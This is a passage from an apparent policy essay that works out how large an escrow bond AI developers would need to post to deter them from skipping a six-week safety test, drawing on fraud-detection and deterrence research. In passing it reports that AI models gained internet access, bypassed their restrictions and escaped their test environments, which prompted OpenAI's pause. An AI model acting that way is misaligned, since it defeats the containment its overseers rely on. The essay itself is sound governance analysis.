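But the second lab still arrives six weeks later. The lead lasts only if the first lab uses those weeks to do something its rival can't undo, such as signing up customers for years, buying scarce chips or extending its lead in time as well as in capability. It might do so, but a prospectus has to describe risks and ambitions, and a company's plan to close the loop is weak evidence about what happens to its competitors afterwards.

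Leads in this industry have been short so far. OpenAI was clearly ahead when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, but Google and Anthropic had comparable models within about a year. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) put Anthropic in first place but warned that the lead could be "fleeting" and that the market was unlikely to be winner-take-all. Mowshowitz judged that by the next quarter Anthropic was struggling relative to OpenAI, though he expected growth to pick up again.

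Competitors also stay close behind. In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which include the strongest models that anyone can download and run. A company that won the race by six weeks would still face free or cheap competition within a year.

PitchBook gives a lead in benchmark scores a half-life of 6 to 12 months, so between a quarter and a half of it is left after a year. It argues that switching costs don't fade like that. Anthropic's coding tool is built into its customers' software and compliance procedures, and open-weight models can match its scores more easily than they can replace it. That may be right about the largest customers, but Anthropic's weak third quarter suggests that many others can still move their spending.

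This evidence suggests that a single early release is unlikely to produce a lasting lead, and the working figure of a tenth of a percentage point already allows for a fairly permanent one. Automated research is the best reason to doubt that leads will keep fading, because every lead that faded did so while people were doing most of the research. But automated research also helps followers, especially if they can buy or download a model nearly as good as the leader's. A regulator should probably revisit w with each new bond, and raise it if the gap between first and second place starts to widen from one release to the next.

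### The delays of late 2026

A few recent decisions by developers offer a check on these numbers, since each company gave up some time in the race and presumably considered what that time was worth.

Amodei says that Anthropic delayed its pretraining from November to January to improve alignment and the security of its model weights (the files that make up a trained model), and that no incident prompted the decision. If six weeks of research were worth $35 billion to Anthropic, the delay was an extraordinary sacrifice, so one might conclude that six weeks are worth much less.

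Anthropic's delay does not show that G is generally small. A thief who copied the weights would wipe out Anthropic's lead, so part of the delay protected the lead that waiting seemed to put at risk. Anthropic also chose when to wait and for how long, and could have changed its mind if a rival had pulled ahead. The delay shows that the company thought waiting was worth more than going ahead on this occasion. A bond is for occasions when the company thinks the opposite, and G may be far higher then.

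The delay is also hard to isolate. Roger Dearnaley points out in a comment on StanislavKrym's post that Anthropic was taking other costly steps at the same time, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

Investors heard about a delay earlier. *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported on October 26 that the prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new model, probably the same one. According to EconoTimes, the delay was meant to protect the weights from theft. The prospectus warns that safety measures may slow Anthropic's progress compared with its competitors and affect its revenue growth. Lawyers write such warnings to cover what might happen, and this one doesn't estimate the monetary value of a month. But it confirms that the company sees a link between delay and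 competitive position, which is the link w measures.

Anthropic's shares had been trading for 11 days when Amodei published his essay, but the price change that day is a poor measure of what investors thought six weeks were worth, because they had known about a delay for a month and the essay contained much else. A surprise announcement of only a delay would be a better test, and a regulator could look for one among all the listed developers.

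The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). If Anthropic's own arrival slipped by only that much, Gan's formula would value the loss at roughly $2 billion instead of $35 billion.

However, the forecast concerns when dangerous capabilities appear, which is a different quantity from G. If a rival would have reached those capabilities at about the same time, the date barely moves however much ground Anthropic loses. The forecast is good evidence that one company's delay does little to slow the field, but it is at most suggestive about G. It does fit the idea that a developer can keep much of its research going while one large training run is on hold.

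OpenAI's September pause was shorter and had a clearer cause. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it began on September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access, and ended on October 1. OpenAI continued to sell its existing models, so the pause hurt its competitive position more than its current sales. At Gan's odds, those 11 days would be worth about $9 billion.

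OpenAI put no figure on the competitive cost of the pause. A figure would have been hard to interpret anyway, because a company whose model has just bypassed its restrictions has strong reasons to stop. It may fear a worse incident, a lawsuit or new legislation. OpenAI's decision shows that those reasons outweighed the cost of an 11-day pause, but not how much it would have paid to avoid the same pause if there had been no incident.

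These episodes make the largest estimates of G harder to believe, at least for companies that expect to be in the race for years, but they don't set a lower bound on G and are consistent with $2 billion. The best evidence would be what a developer has paid to save time, such as the premium for renting computing capacity at short notice. The regulator can ask the developer for those rental contracts along with the sales forecasts.

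### Ambition and fear

A developer might breach because it wants to get ahead or because it thinks a rival is about to. The test and the early release are the same in both cases, but bonds on the other developers affect the two motives very differently.

In this example, two evenly matched firms are each worth $2 trillion if they win and $500 billion if they lose, or $1.25 trillion on average. A firm that releases early while the other waits gains one percentage point in its chance of winning, worth $15 billion, at the other's expense. Each skipped test also adds half a percentage point to the chance of a disaster that ruins both firms, as in Gan's model. This added risk costs each firm about $6 billion on average, whichever one skipped the test. The ordinary commercial gain is small beside these amounts, so the table leaves it out.

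The ambitious firm values the extra chance of winning at the full $15 billion. The fearful firm would hate to fall behind but puts no value on getting ahead. The table shows how much better or worse off each would be than if both firms waited.

| What happens | Ambitious firm | Fearful firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms wait | 0 | 0 |
| Only this firm releases early | +$9 billion | −$6 billion |
| Only the rival releases early | −$21 billion | −$21 billion |
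| Both release early | −$12 billion | −$12 billion |

The ambitious firm's G is $9 billion whether or not its rival waits. If the rival also releases early, the gain comes from losing $12 billion instead of $21 billion. A bond on the rival therefore does not reduce the ambitious firm's G, and at a p of 0.8 the ambitious firm's own bond has to be at least $11.25 billion. The commercial part of G may even grow when everyone is bonded, since a company that releases a new model while all its competitors wait has the market to itself.

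Two ambitious firms still have a good reason to accept bonds if both must post them, because without bonds they both release early and each is $12 billion worse off than if both had waited.

The fearful firm loses $6 billion by releasing early if its rival waits, and gains $9 billion if its rival doesn't. What matters is how likely it thinks the rival is to breach. If that probability is t, its expected gain in billions of dollars is

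9t − 6(1 − t) = 15t − 6

This is positive only if t is above 40 percent. At 50 percent, the firm expects to gain $1.5 billion, and a bond of about $1.9 billion will hold it to its promise. If the firm is certain that the rival will breach, it needs the same $11.25 billion bond as the ambitious firm. If a large enough bond on the rival convinces the firm that the rival will wait, the firm's own G is negative and it will keep its promise without a bond.

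Fudenberg and Koh find the same pattern in their much richer model. Firms race when the danger of disaster is low and hold back when it is high. In between, both outcomes are stable, and two firms that would each prefer restraint can end up racing because each expects the other to. Common bonds would do the most good for the least money in this middle range.

The companies describe themselves as fearful of reckless rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI both call for restraint across the industry, although Anthropic delayed its pretraining unilaterally. These calls may be sincere, but an ambitious firm would make them too, since fear is a more respectable motive than a wish to dominate. A regulator can't tell a fearful firm from an ambitious one by its statements, so it has to size the bond for an ambitious firm and treat any reduction in fear as a margin of safety.

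A firm does worst when it is the only one bonded, because it waits while its rival goes ahead, which leaves it $21 billion behind. Gan reaches a similar conclusion about unilateral restraint in general. When one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the others slow only part of the way, and risk falls far less than under a rule that binds everyone. In his main case, a common rule lengthens the race from 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 6 percent. The scenario is invented, but these differences are large enough to remain even if its assumptions are quite inaccurate.

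A developer could reasonably insist that its bond take effect only when its main rivals have posted theirs. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 might post bonds together. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia all signed it, committing themselves to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each lab has as much to gain from hurrying as before. A bond on a waiting period would add a penalty for the length of the wait.

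An American agreement would leave out developers in China, and the fearful firm might say that it is really afraid of them. This is a weak excuse when the test takes only six weeks. If Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind, a six-week wait doesn't let them overtake, and the delays don't add up from one model to the next as long as research continues during each test. The excuse would be much stronger if the delay were the years of slowdown that Lifland wants, which is partly why he thinks international coordination is likely to be necessary.

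### A firm that expects to fail if it complies

The analysis so far assumes that the company will still exist to bear the loss of its bond. Suppose a developer is running out of cash while a competitor is about to launch a better model. It thinks it has a 10 percent chance of surviving if it waits six weeks and 40 percent if it releases now. If it survives, it will be worth $50 billion to its owners, and if it fails, its creditors will take whatever is left, including any bond returned from escrow.

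An early release raises its chance of survival by 30 percentage points, so G is $15 billion, and the deterrence condition gives a bond of $18.75 billion. But the owners care about the bond only if the company survives. Again in billions of dollars, waiting is worth

0.1 × (50 + B) = 5 + 0.1B

to them, and releasing early, with a 20 percent chance of keeping the bond, is worth

0.4 × (50 + 0.2B) = 20 + 0.08B

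The owners will wait only if 0.02B is at least 15, which requires a bond of at least $750 billion. If an early release gave the company a 50 percent chance of survival, the terms in B would be equal and no bond would be large enough, because the owners would expect to lose as much of it by waiting as by releasing early.

This is a new form of the judgment-proof problem, because setting the money aside in advance can't make the owners care about money that will go to creditors.

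If the investors post the bond from their own funds and get it back on day 42 even if the company fails, waiting is worth 5 + B to them and releasing early is worth 20 + 0.2B. A bond of $18.75 billion is then enough again. Investors in a failing company are unlikely to volunteer for this, so a regulator would have to require it while the company was still healthy. The alternative is to stop the release with something other than a bond, such as a court order.

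No leading developer is obviously in this position. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion of cash at Anthropic. But according to Rijo, the company has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing, which is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Commitments on that scale make sense only if sales keep growing very fast. A developer that has made them and then falls behind could go from comfortable to desperate within a few quarters. A bond that the regulator sized while the developer was doing well would then stop deterring it just when it was most tempted to skip the test.

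## Raising the amount for missed breaches, late forfeiture and estimation errors

The gain from breach (G) for the six-week test is about $2 billion, including the value of a small chance of a lasting lead. If the chance of forfeiture (p) is 0.8, the bond needs to be $2.5 billion. That amount is enough only if 0.8 is realistic, the developer loses the money promptly and the estimate of G is not too low.

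### How much corporate fraud comes to light

The record of broken AI commitments is too short for anyone to estimate how many go unnoticed. Corporate fraud is the best comparison, but researchers can count only the frauds that someone found.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used a scandal to get around this. When the energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001, it brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. Andersen's clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers were looking too. The estimate has four steps:

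1. Take 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other large companies.
2. In each group, count the frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.
3. Assume that fraud had been equally common in both groups. On eight measures for 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients were not significantly worse than other companies.
4. Assume that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients. The rate of exposed fraud at the other companies, divided by the rate at the former Andersen clients, is then the share of fraud that normally comes to light.

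That share ranged from 29 percent for fraud that auditors caught to 52 percent for cases that led to enforcement releases by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The best estimate is 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. The true share is probably lower, because some fraud at the former Andersen clients must have stayed hidden. Some counts are small, with only 21 frauds in the auditor category. But from 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny faded, the two groups no longer differed significantly, which supports the method.

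If p were 0.33, the bond for a $2 billion gain would be $6.1 billion. Across the confidence interval it would run from $4.4 billion to $8.3 billion.

Those figures cover only detection. If a detected breach is proved 90 percent of the time, and the developer loses a court challenge 90 percent of the time, p is 0.33 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.27, and the bond is $7.5 billion.

### Release dates, auditors and whistleblowers

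An early release is almost certain to be detected, because a company that releases a model to the public announces it, whereas people who commit fraud try to hide it. With the same allowances for proof and for the courts, p is 0.81, close to the 0.8 in the running example.

A breach that is detected quickly can still be hard to prove. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which its chief executive called the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within days a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called its own wording "ambiguous". The release was public, but the two sides still disagreed about whether it was a breach. A promise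 with a specific date avoids this kind of dispute.

Promises about what happens inside a company are much harder to check. The rubric in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) covers rewards for people who report flaws and programmes for detecting insider threats. A company has to advertise the rewards if it wants anyone to claim them, but it has good reasons not to disclose how it monitors its staff.

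Regulators can't rely on developers to report themselves. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The institute thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be partly to blame.

Outside auditors can raise p for hidden breaches, but not yet to near 0.8. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches the lowest level, at which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. An audit's conclusions can also go out of date within days or weeks. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models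 and would benefit from more auditing, so what they say about its limits is credible.

Auditors also need a reason to speak up. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 17 percent, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. An auditor who exposed a fraud was more likely to lose the client than one who stayed silent. After a new standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, their share rose from 6 to 24 percent, although Enron had made everyone more alert by then. The draft agreement removes part of the problem by having the panel choose the evaluator.

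Employees are probably the best source for hidden breaches, and they seem to respond more to money than to legal protection. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the job protections in a 2002 law had any effect. Of the employees who gave their names, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concentrates on protection, including whether it should extend to contractors, but the fraud evidence suggests that protection alone won't raise p much.

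Rewarding a whistleblower conflicts with the principle that nobody should profit from a forfeiture, but the conflict is tolerable if the whistleblower only supplies evidence and the reward is a fixed sum. A reward of 15 percent of a $2.5 billion bond would be $375 million, which seems excessive when successful whistleblowers who sued on the government's behalf collected $46.7 million on average in Dyck and colleagues' sample. If a $50 million reward raised the probability of detecting a breach, p, from 0.33 to 0.5, the bond for a $2 billion gain would fall from $6.1 billion to $4 billion.

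People at AI companies do talk, but they may talk late. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees e-mailed warnings to top executives months before the company's models escaped their test environments. The public learned of those e-mails only in September 2026. If the agent returns a bond on day 42, the bond can't deter a breach that comes to light on day 90.

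Dividing by p also makes sense only for deliberate breaches. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a model of the sums that providers of expert services might pledge against failure, makes this point about AI errors, which happen by chance. If a developer exposes its model for an hour through a misconfigured server, multiplying the penalty mostly punishes bad luck. The draft agreement should exempt accidental access that the developer ends promptly, or set a smaller charge for it.

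### Delay and the interest on the bond

A company that expects to pay a fine in three years can invest the money until then. At 10 percent a year, a fine of $2.5 billion due in three years costs it $1.88 billion today. To have the same effect as an immediate fine of $2.5 billion, the delayed fine would have to be 1.33 times as large, or $3.3 billion.

A cash bond largely avoids this. A developer that keeps its promise gets the money back on day 42. If it releases the model on day 20 and the panel opens a case, the money stays in escrow, so the developer is without it from day 42 however long the dispute lasts. Only the delay between the start of the test and day 42 matters. At 10 percent a year, that delay adds about 1 percent to the bond, raising it from $2.5 billion to $2.53 billion.

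This works only if the developer doesn't receive interest during the dispute. Suppose the escrow account earns 4 percent a year and pays that interest to the developer. Over three years the payments would be worth about 10 percent of the bond in today's money, so the bond would have to rise to about $2.8 billion. A simpler rule is to keep the interest in the account and pay it to whoever finally gets the bond. A compliant developer then receives it, which reduces the cost of posting the bond from 10 percent a year to 6 percent.

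If a surety or a bank guarantees the bond instead, the developer keeps the use of its money during the dispute, so the amount should rise as it would for a fine. The agreement could avoid the increase by requiring that, as soon as the panel opens a case, the guarantor pay into escrow and the developer repay the guarantor.

The return date is a harder problem for breaches that the developer can hide, such as giving a business partner early access. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers escrow as a way for a country to show that it is holding back on AI, warns that the country could wait until it got its money back and then break its word. Similarly, a developer that has hidden a breach only needs to wait for its bond to be returned.

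Suppose the chance that a secret breach leads to forfeiture is 0.3 if the agent returns the bond on day 42, and 0.6 if the agent holds it for a year. Holding the bond for a year then reduces the amount required for a $2 billion gain from $6.7 billion to $3.3 billion. At a net cost of 6 percent a year, holding the smaller bond for a year costs $200 million, while posting the larger one for 42 days costs about $46 million. The longer period is worthwhile mainly for a developer that can't raise the larger sum.

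### When the estimate is slightly too low

The most serious objection to sizing a bond to the gain is that slightly underestimating the gain can make the bond useless. Polinsky and Shavell (1994), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, show this with an act that is worth $1,000 to the person who commits it. If the court thinks the gain was $950 and charges that amount, the person keeps $50 and goes ahead, whether the act does $2,000 of harm or $200,000. If the court charges for the harm instead, the penalty will usually exceed $1,000 even if the court badly underestimates the harm.

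The working-paper version, Polinsky and Shavell (1993), includes a simulation of a million people who can each commit a harmful act. Their gains range evenly from $1 to $100, and so does the harm, independently of the gain. A court holds people liable if it judges that the harm exceeded the gain. Without errors, only people whose gain is at least as large as the harm go ahead, and society is $16.665 million better off. The results with errors are very different for the two measures:

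| Largest possible error | Welfare if people pay their gain | Welfare if they pay the harm |
|---|---|---|
| $1 in the gain and $1 in the harm | $11.270 million (down 32%) | $16.658 million (down less than 1%) |
| $1 in the gain and $25 in the harm | $10.795 million (down 35%) | $15.948 million (down 4%) |

A one-dollar error does so much damage because the court underestimates the gain about a third of the time. When it does, the person makes a small profit by going ahead, even if they gain $2 and do $90 of harm.

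The simulation assumes that people know the court's error before they act. This is the right assumption for a bond, because the developer knows exactly how much it has posted. Polinsky and Shavell find that harm is also the better measure when people can't predict the error.

They add that charging people the amount they gain fails to deter them, even without errors, if they pay only when harm occurs. Someone who gains $100 from an act with a 50% chance of causing $500 of harm would expect to pay only $50, so they would go ahead. The safety bond avoids this problem because the developer forfeits it for the breach, whether or not harm occurs.

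Polinsky and Shavell also suggest charging the estimated gain plus enough to make deterrence very likely even if the estimate is too low. They think this might be better than charging the full harm, because imposing penalties costs money. In their simulation, an extra dollar would be enough because no estimate of the gain is more than a dollar too low.

Their case for basing the amount on harm also assumes that someone can collect that much. A court would collect the same $10 billion from a developer with $10 billion whether it put the harm at $1 trillion or $2 trillion, so measuring the harm more accurately would not change the amount collected.

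If the developer lost all $10 billion for skipping the test, it would still comply, because the expected loss of $8 billion is four times its $2 billion gain. But the $10 billion is then just the gain plus a very large margin. If the developer lost the money only after a disaster, it would skip the test. So the warning about low estimates and the advice to add a margin still hold, but measuring the harm has no advantage.

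### Covering the largest temptation

If a regulator estimates that G is equally likely to be above or below $2 billion, a bond of $2.5 billion will fail half the time. So the bond should be based on a figure that G is unlikely to exceed.

Suppose the regulator also thinks there is a one-in-six chance that G exceeds $4 billion. A $5 billion bond would then have a one-in-six chance of being too small. If the possible values of G follow a bell curve in percentage terms, cutting that chance to one in twenty would take a bond of about $8 billion.

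Doubling the bond from $2.5 billion to $5 billion costs little compared with the risk it reduces. At a net 6 percent a year, posting the extra money for six weeks costs about $17 million. The larger bond lowers the chance that the developer skips the test from one in two to one in six, and each skipped test adds $5 billion of expected harm. A compliant developer might worry more about losing the bond by mistake. If the chance of that is 1 percent, the extra $2.5 billion adds $25 million to its expected loss.

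G also changes during the test. The developer posts the bond on day 0 but can break its promise on any day before day 42, and it will choose the day when breaking it pays best. Suppose breaking the promise is worth $2 billion in nine tests out of ten, and $6 billion in the tenth, when a rival launches a strong model on day 15. A $3 billion bond covers the average gain of $2.4 billion, but it deters a breach only in the first nine tests and fails when both companies are in a hurry. Deterring a breach in all ten would take a $7.5 billion bond.

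The regulator can't easily wait for the rival's launch and then ask for more money. A developer that is about to break its promise will refuse, and it can lose only what it has already posted.

The developer also knows much more about G than the regulator does. It has its own sales forecasts, hears about rivals' plans from customers and new employees, and knows how good the finished model is. If the regulator asks what six weeks are worth, the developer has a reason to give a low number. The regulator should therefore prefer forecasts that the developer prepared for investors or lenders, since it had a reason to give them high numbers, and should set the margin to cover what those documents may leave out. Even an independent estimate of G that is right on average can be too low when the developer, knowing more, decides to breach.

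### Several promises behind one bond

Suppose a developer also promises to install stronger security for its model weights before the test begins. Skipping the upgrade is worth $1 billion to the developer, and p is only 0.4 because the breach is easier to hide. That promise needs a $2.5 billion bond, the same as the six-week test. A single $2.5 billion bond may not secure both promises, because a developer that breaks both can forfeit it only once.

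But a developer can lose the bond only once. If it breaks both promises, it gains $3 billion. If the chances of forfeiture are independent, it loses the bond with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.88, so its expected loss is $2.2 billion. It will break both, although it would not have broken either one alone.

To prevent this, the bond must be at least $3 billion divided by 0.88, or $3.4 billion. If the hidden breach is discovered only through an investigation of the early release, the combined probability is only 0.8, and the bond must be $3.75 billion. It may need to be larger still if breaking both promises together is worth more than the sum of the separate gains, perhaps because skipping the upgrade lets the developer finish its model sooner.

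Separate bonds would cost $5 billion, so sharing one saves money. But a developer that has already broken one promise and expects to lose the whole bond has no further reason to keep the other. Dickens and colleagues cite an old version of this problem: if the penalty for stealing $10 is death, the thief might as well take $10,000. They mention that an employer could take more or less of a bond depending on the offence. A developer's agreement could do the same, but each part would have to be large enough to deter its own breach, which brings the total back to $5 billion.

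### Why employers pay for supervision

In principle, a regulator could demand an enormous bond instead of raising p, the chance of detecting a breach. Polinsky and Shavell explain the logic for fines. If the authorities raise a fine from $4,000 to $10,000, they can cut the chance of detection from 25 to 10 percent and keep the expected fine at $1,000. They deter just as many people and spend less on inspectors.

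Dickens and colleagues apply this reasoning to employers. In their simplest model, an employer that can ask for a bond of any size spends nothing on monitoring. It relies on the small chance of noticing a shirking worker anyway, and makes the bond large enough to compensate. For the six-week test, a regulator with a 1 percent chance of catching a breach would ask for a bond of $200 billion.

Real employers tend to monitor heavily instead of making a few checks and punishing cheating severely, which Dickens and colleagues call the monitoring puzzle. In 1983 about 7 percent of US private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors. Companies tend to look at every expense claim. Experts thought employers could save up to $3 billion a year by reclaiming the frequent flyer miles their staff earned on business trips, but Dickens and colleagues knew of none that had tried to do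 so through spot checks with heavy penalties.

Legal limits and morale explain much of it, but both matter less for a safety bond that a statute requires. Dickens and colleagues also suspect that people become reluctant to enforce a punishment that seems to exceed the offence. They did not measure this, but it is plausible for a three-person panel deciding whether to take billions of dollars from a company whose early release has hurt nobody.

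If a larger bond lowers p, then raising the bond to make up for a low p lowers p further. A regulator who thinks p is 0.2 asks for $10 billion to deter a breach that would gain the developer $2 billion. Faced with that sum, the panel looks for reasons to excuse the developer, and p falls to 0.1. The regulator then needs $20 billion, which makes the panel even more reluctant to order forfeiture.

A compliant developer could also lose its bond by mistake. Dickens and colleagues doubt that the risk of false accusations explains much of employers' monitoring, because an employer could choose to confiscate bonds only on evidence that never implicates honest workers. The date of a public release is close to that kind of evidence, but signs of a secret breach are often ambiguous. Suppose p is 0.1 and the chance that a compliant developer loses its bond by mistake is 0.05. To deter a breach, the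 bond has to be the $2 billion gain divided by the difference between those probabilities, or $40 billion. A compliant developer would then expect to lose $2 billion on average, as much as it could gain from a breach.

Paying for inspection is the better choice. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the bond for a $2 billion gain from $10 billion to $2.5 billion. This saves the developer about $52 million in financing over the six weeks, enough to employ a large team of inspectors throughout.

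### The amounts

The three adjustments for the six-week test are:

1. Dividing the $2 billion gain by a p of 0.8 gives $2.5 billion.
2. Allowing for the time until day 42, with the interest staying in escrow, gives $2.53 billion.
3. Doubling the result, to cover a gain of up to $4 billion, gives about $5.1 billion.

The table leaves out the 1 percent for timing. Its rows show the largest gain the bond has to deter, so a regulator should add the margin before choosing a row. The 0.8 column suits a public release date, and the 0.33 column is optimistic for a breach inside the company. A ban on using the model internally during the test would need a bond of more than $100 billion, because breaking it would bring the largest gain in the table, about $35 billion, and outsiders would struggle to see the breach.

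| Largest gain to deter | p = 0.9 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.33 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $560 million | $625 million | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | $5 billion |
| $1 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion | $10 billion |
| $2 billion | $2.2 billion | $2.5 billion | $4 billion | $6.1 billion | $20 billion |
| $4 billion | $4.4 billion | $5 billion | $8 billion | $12 billion | $40 billion |
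| $35 billion | $39 billion | $44 billion | $70 billion | $106 billion | $350 billion |

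## Comparing the required bond with what a developer can post

The bond for the six-week test comes to about $5.1 billion, and a ban on internal use during the test could require a bond of more than $100 billion. A developer can post a bond only up to its posting capacity, which is the most it can set aside while still meeting its other obligations.

### Anthropic's cash and commitments

Anthropic is the easiest developer to assess because its prospectus sets out its finances. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Apart from banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*). Anthropic is therefore close to the best case among AI developers for posting a bond.

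Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had received, before fees, about $91.6 billion from its share offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies. Adding these proceeds to its June balance gives about $249 billion.

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than that. The first version of its prospectus gave no total for these commitments, though Parekh counted about $800 billion. The amended version put the total at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing over the next two decades, as Rijo reports. At least $276.2 billion of this is for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic owes them that money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. So the commitments don't reduce the cash Anthropic has today, but they limit how much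 of it the company can afford to lock up.

A rough estimate of its posting capacity goes like this:

1. Spread evenly over 20 years, $895.4 billion is about $45 billion a year.
2. The early years will probably cost more, because some of the largest contracts are five-year leases. Doubling the average gives $90 billion for the coming year.
3. Allowing for salaries and the fees on the share sale, Anthropic should keep about $100 billion.
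4. That leaves about $150 billion.

The estimate is cautious because it leaves out revenue, which was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter. But it assumes that shareholders would accept 60 percent of the company's cash being held in escrow, when many of them bought shares so the company could buy computers.

Borrowing would not help much. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to take up to $42 billion of notes, but only in place of rent, so they would provide no cash. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Many of Anthropic's customers can leave easily, so its capacity to post a bond would shrink if it fell behind its rivals, which is also when it would be most tempted to release a model early.

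### Developers with less money

OpenAI is still a private company, so outsiders have to rely on press reports of its finances. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites Financial Times figures that put quarterly operating losses at $13.5 billion for OpenAI and $567 million for Anthropic. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes an investor presentation showing that OpenAI had raised its target for computing spending by more than $250 billion in five months.

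OpenAI burns $45 billion a year, or about $5.2 billion every six weeks, which is almost exactly the amount of the bond. Posting the bond would double the cash leaving the company during the test, but OpenAI would get the money back on day 42. A company with a year's cash in reserve could manage that. If OpenAI had $60 billion and kept $40 billion to cover next year's losses, it could post up to $20 billion. That would be enough for the six-week test but not for a $100 billion bond.

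Much smaller developers may still be able to post a bond, because the amount they need is smaller too. MiniMax, a Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, had revenue of about $117 million in the first half of 2026 and an adjusted net loss of $293 million, according to 北京商报's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026). Its chief executive said its annualized revenue had passed $800 million by August. The middle estimate of the ordinary commercial gain was about two days of revenue, which for MiniMax is $4.4 million at the $800 million rate.

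The value of a lasting lead does not shrink with revenue in the same way, since any company that came to dominate AI would win the same prize. But a company far behind gains less from a head start. For Anthropic, the early release added a tenth of a percentage point to its chance of winning a $1.5 trillion prize, which was worth $1.5 billion. If MiniMax has a 1 percent chance of winning and Anthropic has one in three, the same head start is worth about $67 million to MiniMax, less than a twentieth as much. MiniMax's total gain is then about $71 million. With p at 0.8 and the amount doubled as a margin for error, its bond would be about $180 million. That is far less than $5.1 billion, though still a heavy burden for a company losing nearly $50 million a month.

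A single fixed amount for every developer would therefore be a mistake, because it would exclude small developers without deterring large ones any better.

### Why a developer might refuse

The interest rate on the Broadcom notes is a rough guide to what it costs Anthropic to lock up money. The notes carry interest of 9 percent a year, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a Breach Period. The lower rate is close to the 10 percent assumed so far, so it is still reasonable to assume a net cost of 6 percent a year after subtracting the 4 percent interest earned on the escrow account.

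At that rate, posting $5.1 billion for six weeks would cost $35 million, less than five hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Keeping it in escrow permanently would cost $306 million a year. If a developer had to pay 13 percent for funds, those costs would rise to $53 million for six weeks and $459 million a year.

The other costs are larger. If a compliant developer has a 1 percent chance of losing the bond by mistake, its expected loss is $51 million. It also gives up the freedom to release early when a rival launches a strong model, and that freedom could be worth billions. The bond is meant to prevent such early releases, but losing the freedom to make them gives a developer good reason not to volunteer for a bond.

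Developers should arguably volunteer anyway. A developer that intends to keep its promise expects to pay about $86 million for the bond, including interest and the risk of a mistake, while one that intends to break it expects to lose $4.1 billion. Posting the bond would therefore be convincing evidence of good faith, and $86 million is less than half a day's revenue for Anthropic. If customers or governments valued that assurance even modestly, some developer should have posted a bond by now. Perhaps few customers care whether a model had six weeks of outside testing, or perhaps developers value their freedom to change course more than they admit.

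Competition is the more respectable explanation. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will accept embedded evaluators but won't slow frontier development on its own, because it thinks measures beyond the evaluators have to apply across the industry. A month later, Anthropic did delay a training run on its own, but it kept the right to resume at any time. A bond would take away that right, and the only bonded company could be held back while its rivals continued.

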